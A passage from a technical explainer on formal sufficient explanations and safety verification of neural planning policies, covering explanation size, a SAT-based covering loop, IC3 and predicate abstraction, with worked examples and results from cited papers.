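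*Monotone* policies are easier still. In the warning-light example, turning on more lights never changes the machine's decision from stopping to carrying on. To test whether certain lights explain a stop, we can turn all the others off and run the policy once. If the machine still stops, it stops in every completion. Blanc and colleagues describe a classic algorithm that uses this property to find an explanation with at most *C*(π) variables, running the policy at most once per variable.

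In planning, the most useful variables to leave out of an explanation are those that make no difference to the task, such as the day of the week in Yvette's policy. If the network has learned to ignore them, an explanation can leave them open throughout the run. Many of the explanations that Selvey and colleagues found were shorter because they left out static and implied facts. Leaving out those facts does not help in the same way, because it adds no possible states to the family.

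### What makes explanations grow

Adding steps to a run never makes its smallest explanation smaller, because any partial state that explains the first ten actions also explains the first nine. Explaining Yvette's first action takes three facts, and explaining her whole trip takes four.

The growth depends on how many new facts the later decisions depend on. Suppose a security robot walks past 20 doors and locks each one it finds unlocked. Each decision depends only on where the robot is and whether that door is locked, but the run as a whole depends on all 20 doors. If the robot instead turned the key at every door without checking, and this were harmless, an explanation wouldn't need to specify whether any of the doors was locked. Its family would be about a million times as large, although the robot would do some unnecessary work.

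This growth is limited because we can always explain a run by combining explanations of its individual decisions and leaving out any facts that earlier actions supply. If three facts explain each of a run's 20 decisions, the explanation of the whole run needs at most 60 facts, and far fewer if the decisions use the same ones.

A trained network's scores may depend a little on every input, but a small explanation can still exist if one action is far enough ahead. Take a network with no hidden layer and 40 Boolean variables, each of which can reduce the chosen action's lead by at most 0.03. If the lead is 1, we can leave 33 variables open, which covers about 8.6 billion states, because together they can reduce the lead by at most 0.99. If the lead is 0.3, we can leave only nine open, which covers 512 states. A single close decision in a long run can therefore make the explanation large.

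Another problem is that a network learns from states that come up in training, but an explanation has to hold in all completions, including those with combinations of values that never came up in training. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* describes this as a general weakness of methods that mix values from different inputs. If a policy behaves erratically when Yvette has both cash and a pass, an explanation may have to exclude that case even if it never occurred in training. Constraints on the possible states help only if the combination is impossible, not merely rare.

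### Smaller explanations within a radius

With continuous states, an explanation can be short simply because its open variables may vary only within a small radius. *VeriX* (2022) notes that the explanation is empty if no change within the radius alters the output, and is the whole input if changing any single feature can alter it.

Bassan and colleagues measured how the radius affects explanation size for a network that classifies handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. When the radius increased from 0.007 to 0.012, a factor of 1.7, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels to 219, a factor of 3.7. Sizes also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 96 pixels at the smaller radius.

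*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports the same pattern on tables of medical and financial data. The numbers below are the average sizes of the smallest explanations, excluding trivial cases.

| Radius | Breast cancer, 30 features | Credit, 20 features | Home loans, 23 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.00 | Too few non-trivial cases | Too few non-trivial cases |
| 0.1 | 4.45 | 1.79 | 2.77 |
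| 0.2 | 6.29 | 2.80 | 3.88 |
| 0.5 | 9.76 | 3.76 | 5.59 |

The shorter explanations at small radii do not necessarily cover more inputs. With ten open variables, halving the radius divides the volume of the family of covered inputs by 1,024. Opening more variables offsets some of this loss but changes the family's shape. The digit explanations with a radius of 0.007 let more pixels change, while those with a radius of 0.012 let fewer pixels change by a larger amount, so neither family contains the other. Explanation sizes from two experiments are comparable only if the radii are the same.

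For Boolean variables, a natural distance is the number of variables that have changed. Limiting the radius can sometimes let an explanation cover a much larger family of states. In the majority policy with 39 variables, all true, changing up to 19 of them never alters the action. The empty explanation is therefore sufficient within a distance of 19 and covers exactly half of all states, about 275 billion. The best partial state without a radius covers only 524,288. At a distance of 20, the smallest sufficient explanation grows from no variables to 20.

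This distance also works for whole runs if actions have unconditional effects. Taking the same action in two states sets the overwritten variables to the same values and leaves the others unchanged, so the states never differ in more variables than before. We can therefore use the same limit at every step. For policies that depend on the balance of many facts, such as majority, "at most 19 changes" may describe a family better than any list of fixed facts.

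### Training for small explanations

Engineers can train a network to have small explanations. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* presents a method in which the network outputs both its usual prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for each input feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation.

Each training step runs the network twice. The second run keeps the features in the explanation and changes the others. Training then minimises

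prediction loss + *λ* × faithfulness loss + *ξ* × size loss.

The prediction loss penalises wrong answers, the faithfulness loss penalises a different answer in the second run, and the size loss is the sum of the feature scores. The size loss is necessary because the complete input would otherwise be a perfect explanation. A larger *ξ* gives smaller explanations that fail more often.

The changed features can take a fixed value such as zero, random values, or values chosen by an attack. The attack comes closest to testing whether an explanation is sufficient. It repeatedly adjusts the changed features, within a radius of 0.12, in the direction most likely to change the prediction. The table shows the results for image classifiers trained against this attack.

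| Images | Share of the input in the explanation | Explanations that survived the attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7% |

For digits, 1.42% of the pixels is about 11 pixels. The proved explanations of the ordinary digit network tested by Bassan and colleagues averaged 153 pixels at a radius of only 0.01. Training may well make explanations much smaller, but the two networks are different, and the 11-pixel explanations have not been proved sufficient. The network was trained to make them sufficient, but the attack showed that 0.72% of them are not, and the rest may have exceptions that the attack missed.

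Missed exceptions can make explanations look smaller than they should be. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* tested this by replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. On the credit data, the average explanation shrank from 3.76 features to 2.67, but a verifier confirmed only 31% of the sampled explanations. On the home-loan data, the average fell from 5.59 to 3.04, and the verifier confirmed 25%.

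A trained explanation, like a suggestion from Anchors, is still a good candidate to give to a verifier, and the network produces it in a single pass. For a run, we could combine the trained explanations of its decisions and check the result step by step. The published experiments cover images and text, so we don't yet know how well this works for planning policies.

The training also has drawbacks. The second run doubles the computation, and the attack adds more. On film reviews, where the changed words were random, the explanations included half the text. Accuracy on the two text tasks fell by less than 1%.

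Selvey and colleagues used a simpler method, adding a sparsity penalty during training. The penalty may leave some inputs with no connection to the output. An explanation never needs these inputs, and we can identify them from the network's connections without a verifier.

But a network with few connections can still need large explanations. A network can compute parity with only a few weights per variable by combining the variables one at a time, yet every explanation has to fix every variable. Conversely, a network can connect to every input and output "go" when their sum exceeds 0.5, in which case one true variable is enough to explain "go". Selvey and colleagues did not compare the sizes of their explanations with those of ordinary policies.

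**Additive networks.** A *neural additive model* passes each input through its own small network and adds up the outputs. Because the inputs do not interact, opening one has the same worst-case effect on the total whatever values the others take. Opening the inputs with the smallest effects first therefore gives a smallest explanation, as it does in a network with no hidden layer.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* compared these smallest explanations with minimal ones found by deleting the least sensitive features first. On the breast-cancer data, the smallest explanations averaged 4.0 features and the minimal ones averaged 16.3. The averages were 5.6 and 9.5 on the home-loan data, and almost equal on the credit data. Deletion can make a network seem to need far more features than it does. Smallest explanations are rarely available for ordinary networks, so most published sizes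 are upper limits on the smallest possible size.

An additive policy is limited because it treats each input separately. It could not control the delivery robot with 32 doors, for example, because the importance of each door depends on which room the robot has to reach.

### How the size changes during training

*STACHE* compares policies at different stages of training by the size of a decision's *robustness region*, the connected set of states around the original state in which the policy keeps the same action. It finds the exact region with a search that changes one variable at each step, moving numerical variables by one unit and switching other variables to any other value. The search stops in a direction once the action changes.

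The family of any sufficient explanation lies inside the region, because we can get from any member of the family to any other by changing open variables one step at a time without changing the action. So no explanation of that decision can cover more states than the region contains. The region may be much larger than the largest family, because it can have any connected shape.

The experiments used a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. A state consists of the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The table compares an untrained policy, one halfway through training and one fully trained.

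| Situation | Untrained | Halfway | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is with the waiting passenger | Drives north into a wall, 9 states | Picks up, 3 states | Picks up, 3 states |
| Taxi must drive south to the passenger | Not reported | Drives north, 1 state | Drives south, 125 states |

The three pickup states differ only in the destination, which does not matter until the passenger is in the taxi. The taxi has to be at the right place, so even a perfect policy would have a small region here.

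For the drive south, the halfway policy's region contained only the original state. Changing any one variable could therefore alter the action, so the only sufficient explanation was the complete state. After full training, the region contained 125 states, with the taxi in the upper part of the grid and many combinations of passenger location and destination. An explanation that fixes the taxi's square can cover at most 20 of these states, because there are five possible passenger locations and four destinations.

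These results suggest that training makes explanations smaller for decisions that should apply widely, but not for decisions that require precise conditions. They come from two states in one small world, so they are more an illustration than a general law.

In a second experiment, region sizes differed greatly within a single trained policy. An agent had to reach a goal in an empty room, and in two different states it chose to move forward. The region for one decision contained 16 states, while the region for the other contained only two. In the state with the smaller region, moving the agent up by one cell made it turn right instead. An engineer could use such results to find decisions that deserve more training before spending time on a verifier.

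The search visits every state in the region, so it works best when the region is small. A region of a billion states would take more than a billion runs of the policy. A faster version stops once it has found the nearest changes that alter the action, but it does not map the whole region.

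## Covering every start state

One explanation determines whether a property holds for one family of start states. To check the property for all start states, we can keep collecting families until they cover every one. Besides the explanation search described above, this needs only a *SAT solver*, a program that finds values for Boolean variables that make a logical formula true, or proves that there are none. Nobody appears to have published a policy verifier that works this way or measured how well one performs. We therefore rely on what follows from the definitions and on evidence from related work.

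### The loop

Let *I* be a formula that is true in exactly the start states we care about, and let *U* describe the start states that no family covers yet.

```
U := I
while the SAT solver finds a state s that satisfies U:
    run π from s until it takes the goal action or repeats a state
    check whether the run has the property
    z := an explanation of the run, found by deletion from s
    record z as proved or failing
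    U := U and "not z"
```

"Not *z*" is a clause that requires at least one variable to differ from its value in *z*. If *z* is "*x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 1", the clause is *x*₁ ∨ ¬*x*₂. For properties such as safety, the search for *z* includes the extra test described earlier.

The loop always ends because there are finitely many start states and every round removes at least one from *U*, since the state *s* is itself a completion of *z*. Even if the verifier times out on every query, deletion returns the complete state *s*, and the round removes only *s*.

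When the solver finds no more states, every start state violates one of the clauses, so it is a completion of some recorded *z* and the result for that family applies to it. If the property is proved for every family, it holds from every start state. Otherwise, the failing families describe exactly the start states from which it does not hold.

A false proof from the verifier would be worse here than in a single explanation, because the loop would exclude the affected start states and never run the policy from them. One check that takes little compute is to run the policy from a few random members of each proved family. The SAT solver's final answer is easier to trust, because many solvers can write out a proof that a separate program checks.

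### Sixteen start states

Suppose a robot on one bank of a river has to reach the other. Four Boolean variables record whether the bridge is open (*x*₁), the ferry is running (*x*₂), a rowing boat is at the dock (*x*₃) and it is raining (*x*₄). The robot takes the bridge if it can, otherwise the ferry, otherwise the boat, and waits if none is available. It always starts on the same bank, so we leave its position out of the explanations.

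| Start state found | What the robot does | Explanation | States covered | Result | Excluding clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | Takes the bridge | *x*₁ = 1 | 8 | Proved | ¬*x*₁ |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | Takes the ferry | *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 1 | 4 | Proved | *x*₁ ∨ ¬*x*₂ |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | Rows | *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 0, *x*₃ = 1 | 2 | Proved | *x*₁ ∨ *x*₂ ∨ ¬*x*₃ |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Waits for ever | *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 0, *x*₃ = 0 | 2 | Fails | *x*₁ ∨ *x*₂ ∨ *x*₃ |

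No state satisfies all four clauses. The first forces *x*₁ to be 0, and the second then forces *x*₂ to be 0. The other two then require *x*₃ to be both 0 and 1. The solver therefore reports that there are no start states left to cover, so the robot gets across from 14 start states and fails from two.

The failing family also shows why the robot fails. These start states have no bridge, ferry or boat, so no policy could get the robot across. The engineers should probably change the set of start states rather than the network.

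The explanation for the ferry includes *x*₁ = 0 because the robot would otherwise take the bridge. By then the loop has already dealt with every state in which the bridge is open, so we could require only that the *uncovered* completions get the same actions. The explanations would then shrink to "*x*₁ = 1", "*x*₂ = 1", "*x*₃ = 1" and the empty partial state. They would have to be read in order, because "*x*₂ = 1" no longer explains taking the ferry by itself. For longer runs, this version also needs the linked queries described earlier, because the excluding clauses restrict only the start state.

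### How many families it takes

Suppose there are *m* Boolean variables and every combination of values is a start state. An explanation that fixes *k* variables covers 2^(*m*−*k*) of the 2^*m* states. If every explanation fixes at least *k* variables, the loop therefore needs at least

2^*m* / 2^(*m*−*k*) = 2^*k* families.

That is 1,024 families for *k* = 10 and about 1.07 billion for *k* = 30, regardless of the number of variables in the state. Explaining one run can take 800 queries in a world with 40 variables and runs of 20 actions. At one second per query, 1,024 families would take about nine and a half days, and 1.07 billion would take about 27,000 years.

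When explanations differ in size, the condition is that

2^(−*k*₁) + 2^(−*k*₂) + … ≥ 1,

where *k*ᵢ is the number of variables that the *i*th explanation fixes. In the river example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. A few large explanations therefore do little harm. For the machine with 39 warning lights, the explanation of carrying on fixes all 39 variables, yet the loop finishes in 40 rounds, with one family for each light and one for the state with no lights on.

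The bound can also be far too low. The majority policy with 39 variables has explanations of 20 variables, so the bound is about a million families. But if exactly 20 variables are true, the only explanation of "go" consists of those 20, so each such state needs its own family. The same applies to "wait" when exactly 20 are false. Covering all 550 billion states therefore takes about 138 billion families, which is hardly better than checking the states one by one.

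The loop also needs at least as many families as there are action sequences, because two start states whose runs have different actions cannot belong to the same family. The security robot with 20 doors to lock has 2²⁰ possible sequences, so it needs over a million families.

We can test for this problem before calling a verifier by running the policy from 1,000 random start states and counting the different action sequences. If there were only 160,000 sequences, all equally common, a sample of this size would contain a repeat more than 95% of the time, and unequal frequencies would make repeats even more likely. A sample without repeats is therefore strong evidence that the loop would need more than 160,000 families.

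Running the policy from every start state can be faster than computing explanations. If one evaluation of the network takes a millisecond, a run of 20 actions takes 0.02 seconds, so an explanation that takes 800 seconds uses as much time as 40,000 runs. It saves time only if its family contains more start states than that. With Boolean variables, it has to leave at least 16 open. If each family contains a single possible state, as in most of the Gripper tests by Selvey and colleagues, the loop still runs the policy from every start state and also makes the solver calls.

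More flexible families reduce the number of rounds. *Inflated* explanations let each variable take a range of values instead of a single value, and *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) studies how to find the ones that cover the most inputs. If a family could allow a set of days, Yvette's rule against Sunday driving would need two families instead of seven to cover her usual start.

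### Stopping early

Most policies of practical size will probably have too many families for the loop to finish. The families found so far are still valid because each has its own proof, and any failing family contains real failures that an engineer can reproduce. The loop has not established anything about start states outside these families.

To report the share proved, we cannot simply add up the sizes of the families, because they may overlap. In the braking example, the families of "obstacle" and "icy and fast" contain four states and two, but they share one, so together they cover five. There are three ways to get the right number:

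- If the families do not overlap, add their sizes.
- Otherwise, use a model counter, a program that counts the solutions of a formula, to find how many start states still satisfy *U*.
- If there are too many clauses for that, draw random start states and check how many belong to a proved family. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is within one percentage point about 95% of the time.

Sampling only compares values, so it needs neither the network nor the verifier. We can also draw start states in proportion to how often they occur in practice, which usually gives a more useful figure. After ten rounds on the machine with 39 warning lights, the loop has covered 99.9% of all states, but the normal state, with every light off, may well be among the remaining 0.1%. It is therefore better to begin with start states from real use than with whatever the SAT solver returns.

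Partial coverage also makes ordinary testing more informative. Suppose the proved families cover 95% of start states, and 3,000 random runs from the other 5% all succeed. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of the uncovered start states fail, or 0.005% of all start states. Without the proofs, the same number of successful runs would bound the overall failure rate only at 0.1%.

If the policy is already in use, a monitor can check whether the current start state belongs to a proved family. If it doesn't, and the model of the world is reliable, one can simulate the run before letting the policy act.

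### The same step in IC3

Engineers have long used a similar search to verify computer hardware. *IC3*, an algorithm for proving that a system never enters an unsafe state, also turns single states into families by dropping variables one at a time.

IC3 maintains a sequence of sets of states, each called a *frame*. As *CIll* (2026) explains, frame *F*ᵢ contains every state the system can reach within *i* steps, and perhaps others. When the last frame contains a bad state, IC3 tries to show that no state in the previous frame leads to it. If one does, IC3 tries to block that predecessor in the same way, one frame earlier. According to *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017), this ends either when the chain of predecessors gets back to a start state, which shows that the property is false, or when two neighbouring frames become identical, which proves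 the property.

Blocking one state at a time would take far too long, so IC3 generalises each one. Let *c* be a partial state that contains the bad state. *Extended CTG Generalization and Dynamic Adjustment of Generalization Strategies in IC3* (2025) gives the condition for excluding its whole family, called *relative induction*:

from every state that is in the frame and outside the family of *c*, one step leads to another state outside the family of *c*.

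IC3 drops a variable from *c* if this condition still holds without it and the larger family contains no start state. This is the same deletion search as in the covering loop, except that it checks whether the system can get into the family at all, instead of whether all completions get the same actions. The frame is similar to *U* in the version of the loop that explains only uncovered states, since both let the test ignore states that earlier rounds have excluded.

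The security robot shows how much the test matters. Suppose the robot starts in the corridor and its policy keeps it there, but from the lobby the policy would send it into the street, which is unsafe. IC3 might find the bad state "in the lobby, with doors 1, 4 and 7 locked and the others unlocked". No corridor state leads to the lobby, whichever doors are locked, so IC3 can drop all 20 doors and learn the clause "not in the lobby", which excludes over a million states.

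"Not in the lobby and not in the street" is an *inductive invariant*. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) defines such an invariant as a condition that holds in every start state, still holds after any step from a state where it holds, and implies safety. The proof doesn't depend on which doors the robot locks, whereas the covering loop would go through every pattern of locked doors, because each gives a different action sequence.

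When IC3 verifies a neural policy, each query covers only one step, but it has to include the network and the effects of every action the network might choose, because the action is not known in advance. The frames can also contain unreachable states in which the network behaves badly, and IC3 has to exclude these before it can finish.

The covering loop has an advantage over IC3 for properties such as reaching the goal. *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant* notes that IC3 works well for safety over unlimited time but falls short on liveness. In the river example, the loop shows from which start states the robot gets across, without any additions. One can use IC3 for a similar question by adding a step counter to the state and treating a missed deadline as unsafe, but this makes the system larger and requires choosing a deadline.

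### The closest published work

The closest work to the covering loop is on classifiers. *From Formal Boosted Tree Explanations to Interpretable Rule Sets* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) turns a boosted tree model, which adds up the scores of many small decision trees, into if-then rules. Each rule is a minimal sufficient explanation of the model's prediction for one input. If the rules cover the entire input space, they are equivalent to the original model. The method can stop at any time and return the rules it has found.

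In the worked example, a classifier sorts irises into three species. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4, *setosa* scores 0.719 and *versicolor* scores −0.403. *Virginica* scores at most 0.304 whatever the other measurements are, so petal length alone is a sufficient explanation for the *setosa* prediction.

A rule that requires a petal length of exactly 1.4 would cover very few flowers, however. The trees compare petal length only with certain thresholds, so Yu and colleagues use those thresholds as the bounds of the rule and try to delete each bound separately. This gives "petal length below 2.60" for *setosa*. For a *versicolor* flower, an earlier method gave lengths from 2.60 to 4.75 and widths below 1.45. Deleting bounds separately raises the upper limits to 4.95 and 1.75. Four such rules cover every possible flower in the example. Two of them overlap, but both predict *virginica*.

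In their experiments, the resulting rule sets were more accurate than those from other leading methods, and their explanations were similar in size. This is encouraging for the general idea, but it does not show how many families a neural policy would need, because the models were trees, each prediction was a single decision, and accuracy on test data does not measure the share of all inputs covered.

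TUPLES, the EU project on trustworthy planning and scheduling behind the 2023 planning paper, took a different route to verification. Its aims included both explaining and verifying sequences of learned decisions, according to AIoDP's *The TUPLES project published 68 publications on Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling* (2026). The project's final summary on CORDIS, the EU's site for research results, lists the paper by Selvey and colleagues under explanations. Under verification, it lists two algorithms that check the safety of policies over many steps, one for neural networks and one for tree ensembles, with speed-ups of 100 to 100,000 times.

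The project also built a debugging loop for tree-ensemble policies that finds unsafe runs and corrects the actions that caused them. It made unsafe policies for loading Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft provably safe. Unlike the covering loop, which only classifies a policy's start states, the debugging loop changes the policy. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* describes one of the project's verifiers, which groups states by chosen conditions instead of by explanations.

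The project's publication list on CORDIS contains no later paper by Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux together. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), including Grastien, have since written about formal explanations as a compromise between compactness and correctness, with the EU's AI Act in mind.

Selvey and colleagues mention an extension that would generate all the minimal explanations of a run. Each round of the loop could then choose the explanation that covers the most start states still in *U*. The full list would not replace the loop, because every explanation in it covers the same start state.

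## Predicate abstraction and reachability as alternatives

Two start states whose runs contain different actions cannot share an explanation, even if both runs are safe for the same simple reason. *Policy predicate abstraction* avoids this limit. It groups states by whether a few chosen conditions are true, such as "the truck carries at least five parcels", and works out which groups the policy can move between. If no path leads from a group containing a start state to a group containing an unsafe state, the policy is safe however long it runs.

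### A truck at a bridge

A truck carrying up to 9 parcels stands in front of a bridge. It can unload one parcel or cross, and it is unsafe for the truck to be on the bridge with 5 or more parcels. The policy crosses with 0 to 3 parcels and unloads with 4 to 8. It also crosses with 9. This fault never showed up in training because the truck always starts with at most 7 parcels. Once the truck is on the bridge, the state no longer changes.

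We start with two conditions, "on the bridge" and "at least 5 parcels". Each can be true or false, so they sort the states into four groups. (The literature calls the conditions *predicates* and the groups *abstract states*.) The policy can move from group *A* to group *B* if

there is a state *s* in *A* such that taking π(*s*) in *s* leads to a state in *B*.

A solver can answer this question with a single copy of the network. For the truck, the possible moves from in front of the bridge are:

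| From | To | Loads that allow the move |
|---|---|---|
| In front, 0–4 parcels | In front, 0–4 parcels | 4 |
| In front, 0–4 parcels | On the bridge, 0–4 parcels | 0 to 3 |
| In front, 5–9 parcels | In front, 0–4 parcels | 5 |
| In front, 5–9 parcels | In front, 5–9 parcels | 6 to 8 |
| In front, 5–9 parcels | On the bridge, 5–9 parcels (unsafe) | 9 |

The last row is a path from a group containing start states to an unsafe group, so we have to check whether a real run follows it. A truck that starts with 6 parcels could reach an unsafe state by crossing, but the policy unloads instead, so the path is *spurious*. It exists only because the state with 6 parcels is in the same group as the state with 9, where the policy does cross.

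Adding the condition "at least 9 parcels" separates those two states. It splits the heavy group in front of the bridge into one group with 5–8 parcels and one with 9, and the policy always unloads in the group with 5–8. The truck can therefore reach only three groups: in front with 0–4, in front with 5–8, and on the bridge with 0–4. None of them is unsafe, which completes the proof.

The covering loop would need eight families here, one for each starting load, because every explanation has to fix the load. If the truck could start with up to 1,000 parcels and the fault appeared only above that, the loop would need 1,001 families, but three groups would still be enough.

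Every step of a real run appears as a move between groups, so the method cannot miss an unsafe run. But some paths through the groups may match no real run, because one step can end in a different state from the one where the next step starts. These extra paths make it harder to prove that a policy reaches its goal. For example, the group with 5–8 parcels has a move to itself, so the groups alone don't rule out the truck unloading forever, although it actually crosses after at most four unloadings. An explanation of each run proves that the truck crosses.

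### Conditions chosen by hand

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced the method for policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. A version that gave every query to a general-purpose solver almost never finished. Using Marabou worked much better. Marabou works with real numbers, so if it returns a solution in which the policy crosses with 8.5 parcels, the program runs it again, once for at most 8 parcels and once for at least 9.

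The researchers supplied the conditions themselves, each of the form "this variable is at least *c*", and varied how many they used. Using few conditions made the groups large, so each query about the network took long, while using many produced too many groups. An intermediate number worked best. Verifying the system with the policy could then be faster than analysing the same system without it, because the policy reaches only some of the groups.

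In Blocksworld, where a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table, the method proved all start states safe once it had every condition except those about costs. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states safe. On a small racetrack, it proved nothing until each group held a single state, whereas running the policy from every start state took less than a second. Running the policy this way ran out of memory on all the other problems. On those problems, bounded model checking, which puts a whole run into one query, got no further than seven steps.

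### Finding the conditions automatically

A year later, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice of conditions in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). Their program starts with no conditions and adds some whenever it finds a spurious path.

The program first checks, without considering the policy, whether the actions on the path can be taken in order from any start state. If not, it works backwards through the actions from the requirement that fails, as in regression, to find conditions that rule out the path. If the actions are possible, it picks one concrete run and checks whether the policy would choose them. If the policy would choose a different action at some point, the program compares the state *s* reached there with the *witness*, the state in the same group where the policy takes the required action. It then adds a condition for each variable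 on which the two states differ. This step, called *witness splitting*, separated 6 parcels from 9.

Checking only one concrete run per path avoids queries with several copies of the network, but it can miss a real unsafe run. The algorithm still reaches the right answer eventually, because each refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group, and this can happen only finitely many times when there are finitely many states.

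The team tested 27 policies with a limit of 12 hours each. Witness splitting proved 14 safe, found 6 unsafe and left 7 undecided. The successful runs took between one second and almost 12 hours. An alternative that separates *s* from every other state was often faster on easy problems but settled only 17 policies. The search order mattered more than the choice of splitting method, as prioritizing the groups that most resemble an unsafe one settled seven more policies than an unguided search. Progress usually stalled at around 80 conditions.

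The experiments compared the method with nuXmv, a general model checker, which received the network as ordinary constraints. None of nuXmv's algorithms proved any policy safe, and its version of IC3 didn't finish on any of the 27 policies. The tool did find all six unsafe policies, and on three of them it was roughly 10 to 20 times faster than the method. Those six had unsafe runs of at most four steps, which suits bounded model checking.

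### Explanations as a source of conditions

Witness splitting adds a condition for every variable that differs between the witness and *s*, including variables the policy ignores. Suppose the truck's state also records its fuel, which has nothing to do with the decision. If the witness has 9 parcels and 2 units of fuel, while *s* has 6 parcels and 8 units of fuel, the program adds the conditions "at least 9 parcels" and "at most 2 units of fuel". Each useless condition can double the number of groups.

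Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023), used explanations to leave such variables out. They adapted VeriX to explain the policy's decision in the witness, and they let variables change only in the direction of *s*. Write *w* for the witness and *a* for the action the policy takes there. For a number *ε* between 0 and 1, a set of variables is *ε-irrelevant* when

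π(*t*) = *a* for every state *t* in which each variable in the set lies at most a fraction *ε* of the way from its value in *w* to its value in *s*, and every other variable has its value in *w*.

Deletion finds one such set that no variable can be added to. The variables outside this set are the relevant ones and form a minimal explanation of the decision within this limited region. The search tries the least sensitive variables first. A variable's sensitivity is the total change in the action scores when that variable moves from its lowest to its highest value.

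Binary search sets *ε* to the smallest value, to within 0.05, at which a variable becomes relevant, and this takes five rounds of deletion. Such a value exists because no variable is relevant at *ε* = 0, where nothing can change, and at least one is relevant at *ε* = 1, where the region includes *s* itself, at which the policy acts differently. For the truck, the policy stops crossing when the load falls from 9 to 8, a third of the way to 6. The load therefore becomes relevant at *ε* = 1/3, while fuel stays irrelevant, so the program adds only a condition about the load.

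It also needs a rule for where to put the dividing line. The team tried the witness's own value (9 parcels), the midpoint between the two states (7.5) and the point given by *ε* (8). Any of these would work for the truck.

The final proof does not use the explanation. The algorithm eventually gets the right answer as long as it selects at least one variable that differs. An unnecessary or missing variable in an explanation therefore slows the algorithm but cannot make an unsafe policy look safe. Such errors matter much more when an explanation is used to extend a result to a whole family.

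### Why the gains were mixed

The experiment tested seven methods of choosing conditions on 18 policies for Blocksworld and the sliding-tile puzzle, with ten runs of each using different random seeds. All seven methods failed to settle the same two policies. Methods based on explanations had the lowest average time on 7 of the other 16, methods that used all variables on 5, the method that used only the most sensitive variable on 3, and the method that chose variables and dividing lines at random on 1.

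Some individual differences were large, in both directions. On one problem with eight blocks, explanations cut the average time from about 13,000 seconds to 4,200, but on another with four blocks, they raised it from about 1,400 seconds to 10,000.

On that eight-block problem, explanations had the intended effect in the steps that deal with the policy's decisions, where the number of added conditions fell from 27 to 11. But the program needed 52 rounds of refinement instead of 36, and it ended with 62 conditions either way. Apparently the program needed the conditions that the explanations had left out, and it added them later while ruling out paths for other reasons.

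Luck also had a large influence on the times, because the solver returns whichever witness it finds first and a different witness leads to different conditions. On at least half of the settled problems, some method's times varied by as much as their average. On nine problems, the times of all seven methods, including the random one, were of the same order of magnitude. Vinzent and colleagues conclude that their problems were probably too small to test the idea. I would add that an explanation of one witness describes the policy's behaviour only along the way to one other state, which may reveal little about where the policy's decisions change elsewhere in the group.

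The results were somewhat clearer for the choice of dividing line. The witness's own value usually worked best, perhaps because it is the only point where the policy's output is known.

### Bounds on the probability of failure

When actions have random outcomes, one may want to prove that the chance of reaching an unsafe state stays below a limit. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends predicate abstraction to this problem. The highest probability of reaching an unsafe group of states in the abstraction is an upper bound on the true risk from any start state.

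A single unsafe path is no longer enough to refute the property, because it may be very unlikely. The program has to collect paths until their total probability exceeds the limit, but it can now make the mistake of adding up paths from different starts. Suppose the limit is 5% and there are two unsafe paths, each with a probability of 3%. If one is possible only from a start with 5 parcels and the other only from a start with 7, the total is 6% but no single start has that risk. The program then adds conditions that separate the two starts.

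The program raises or lowers the limit as it runs to narrow the risk to an interval, so a run that times out still gives a usable result. It finished on 16 of 32 problems within 12 hours. The risk was at least 95% for ten of these. The other six had narrow intervals between 17% and 41%, such as 25% to 27% for a policy in Blocksworld. Blocks can fall onto the table by chance in these versions of the problems, so a high risk is not necessarily due to the policy. Of the 16 unfinished problems, five had intervals narrower than 30 percentage points, while some of the others still had intervals from 10% to 100%.

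Existing probabilistic model checkers solved only one of the 32 problems, and took more than twice as long on it. The largest networks had only two layers of 64 neurons. Restricting the policy to applicable actions, as the theorem of Selvey and colleagues requires, made verification harder here. Verification timed out for 9 of the 13 policies with this restriction, compared with 7 of the other 19.

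### Policies that are easier to verify

The method works for any policy, not just a neural network, as long as a solver can determine whether the policy takes a given action somewhere in a group of states. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* applies it to sums of decision trees trained to imitate neural policies. The solver, Veritas, accepts only a range for each variable, so the paper encodes other conditions as extra trees that subtract a large penalty from an action's score wherever a condition is false.

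The trees usually performed about as well as their teacher networks and were often orders of magnitude faster to verify. The experiments also included networks from Amir and colleagues for a robot with real-valued sensor readings. For one safe network, proving that the robot never drives into a wall took about the same time however many steps away the wall was, because the program kept finding the same simple reason.

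*Formula neural networks* keep the layers of an ordinary network, but each hidden neuron computes "all of these inputs are true" or "at least one of them is". The last layer scores each action with a weighted sum of the results. Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), trained such networks to imitate neural policies on 26 problems and limited each verification to 24 hours.

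| Policy | Runs that reached the goal | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 83% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
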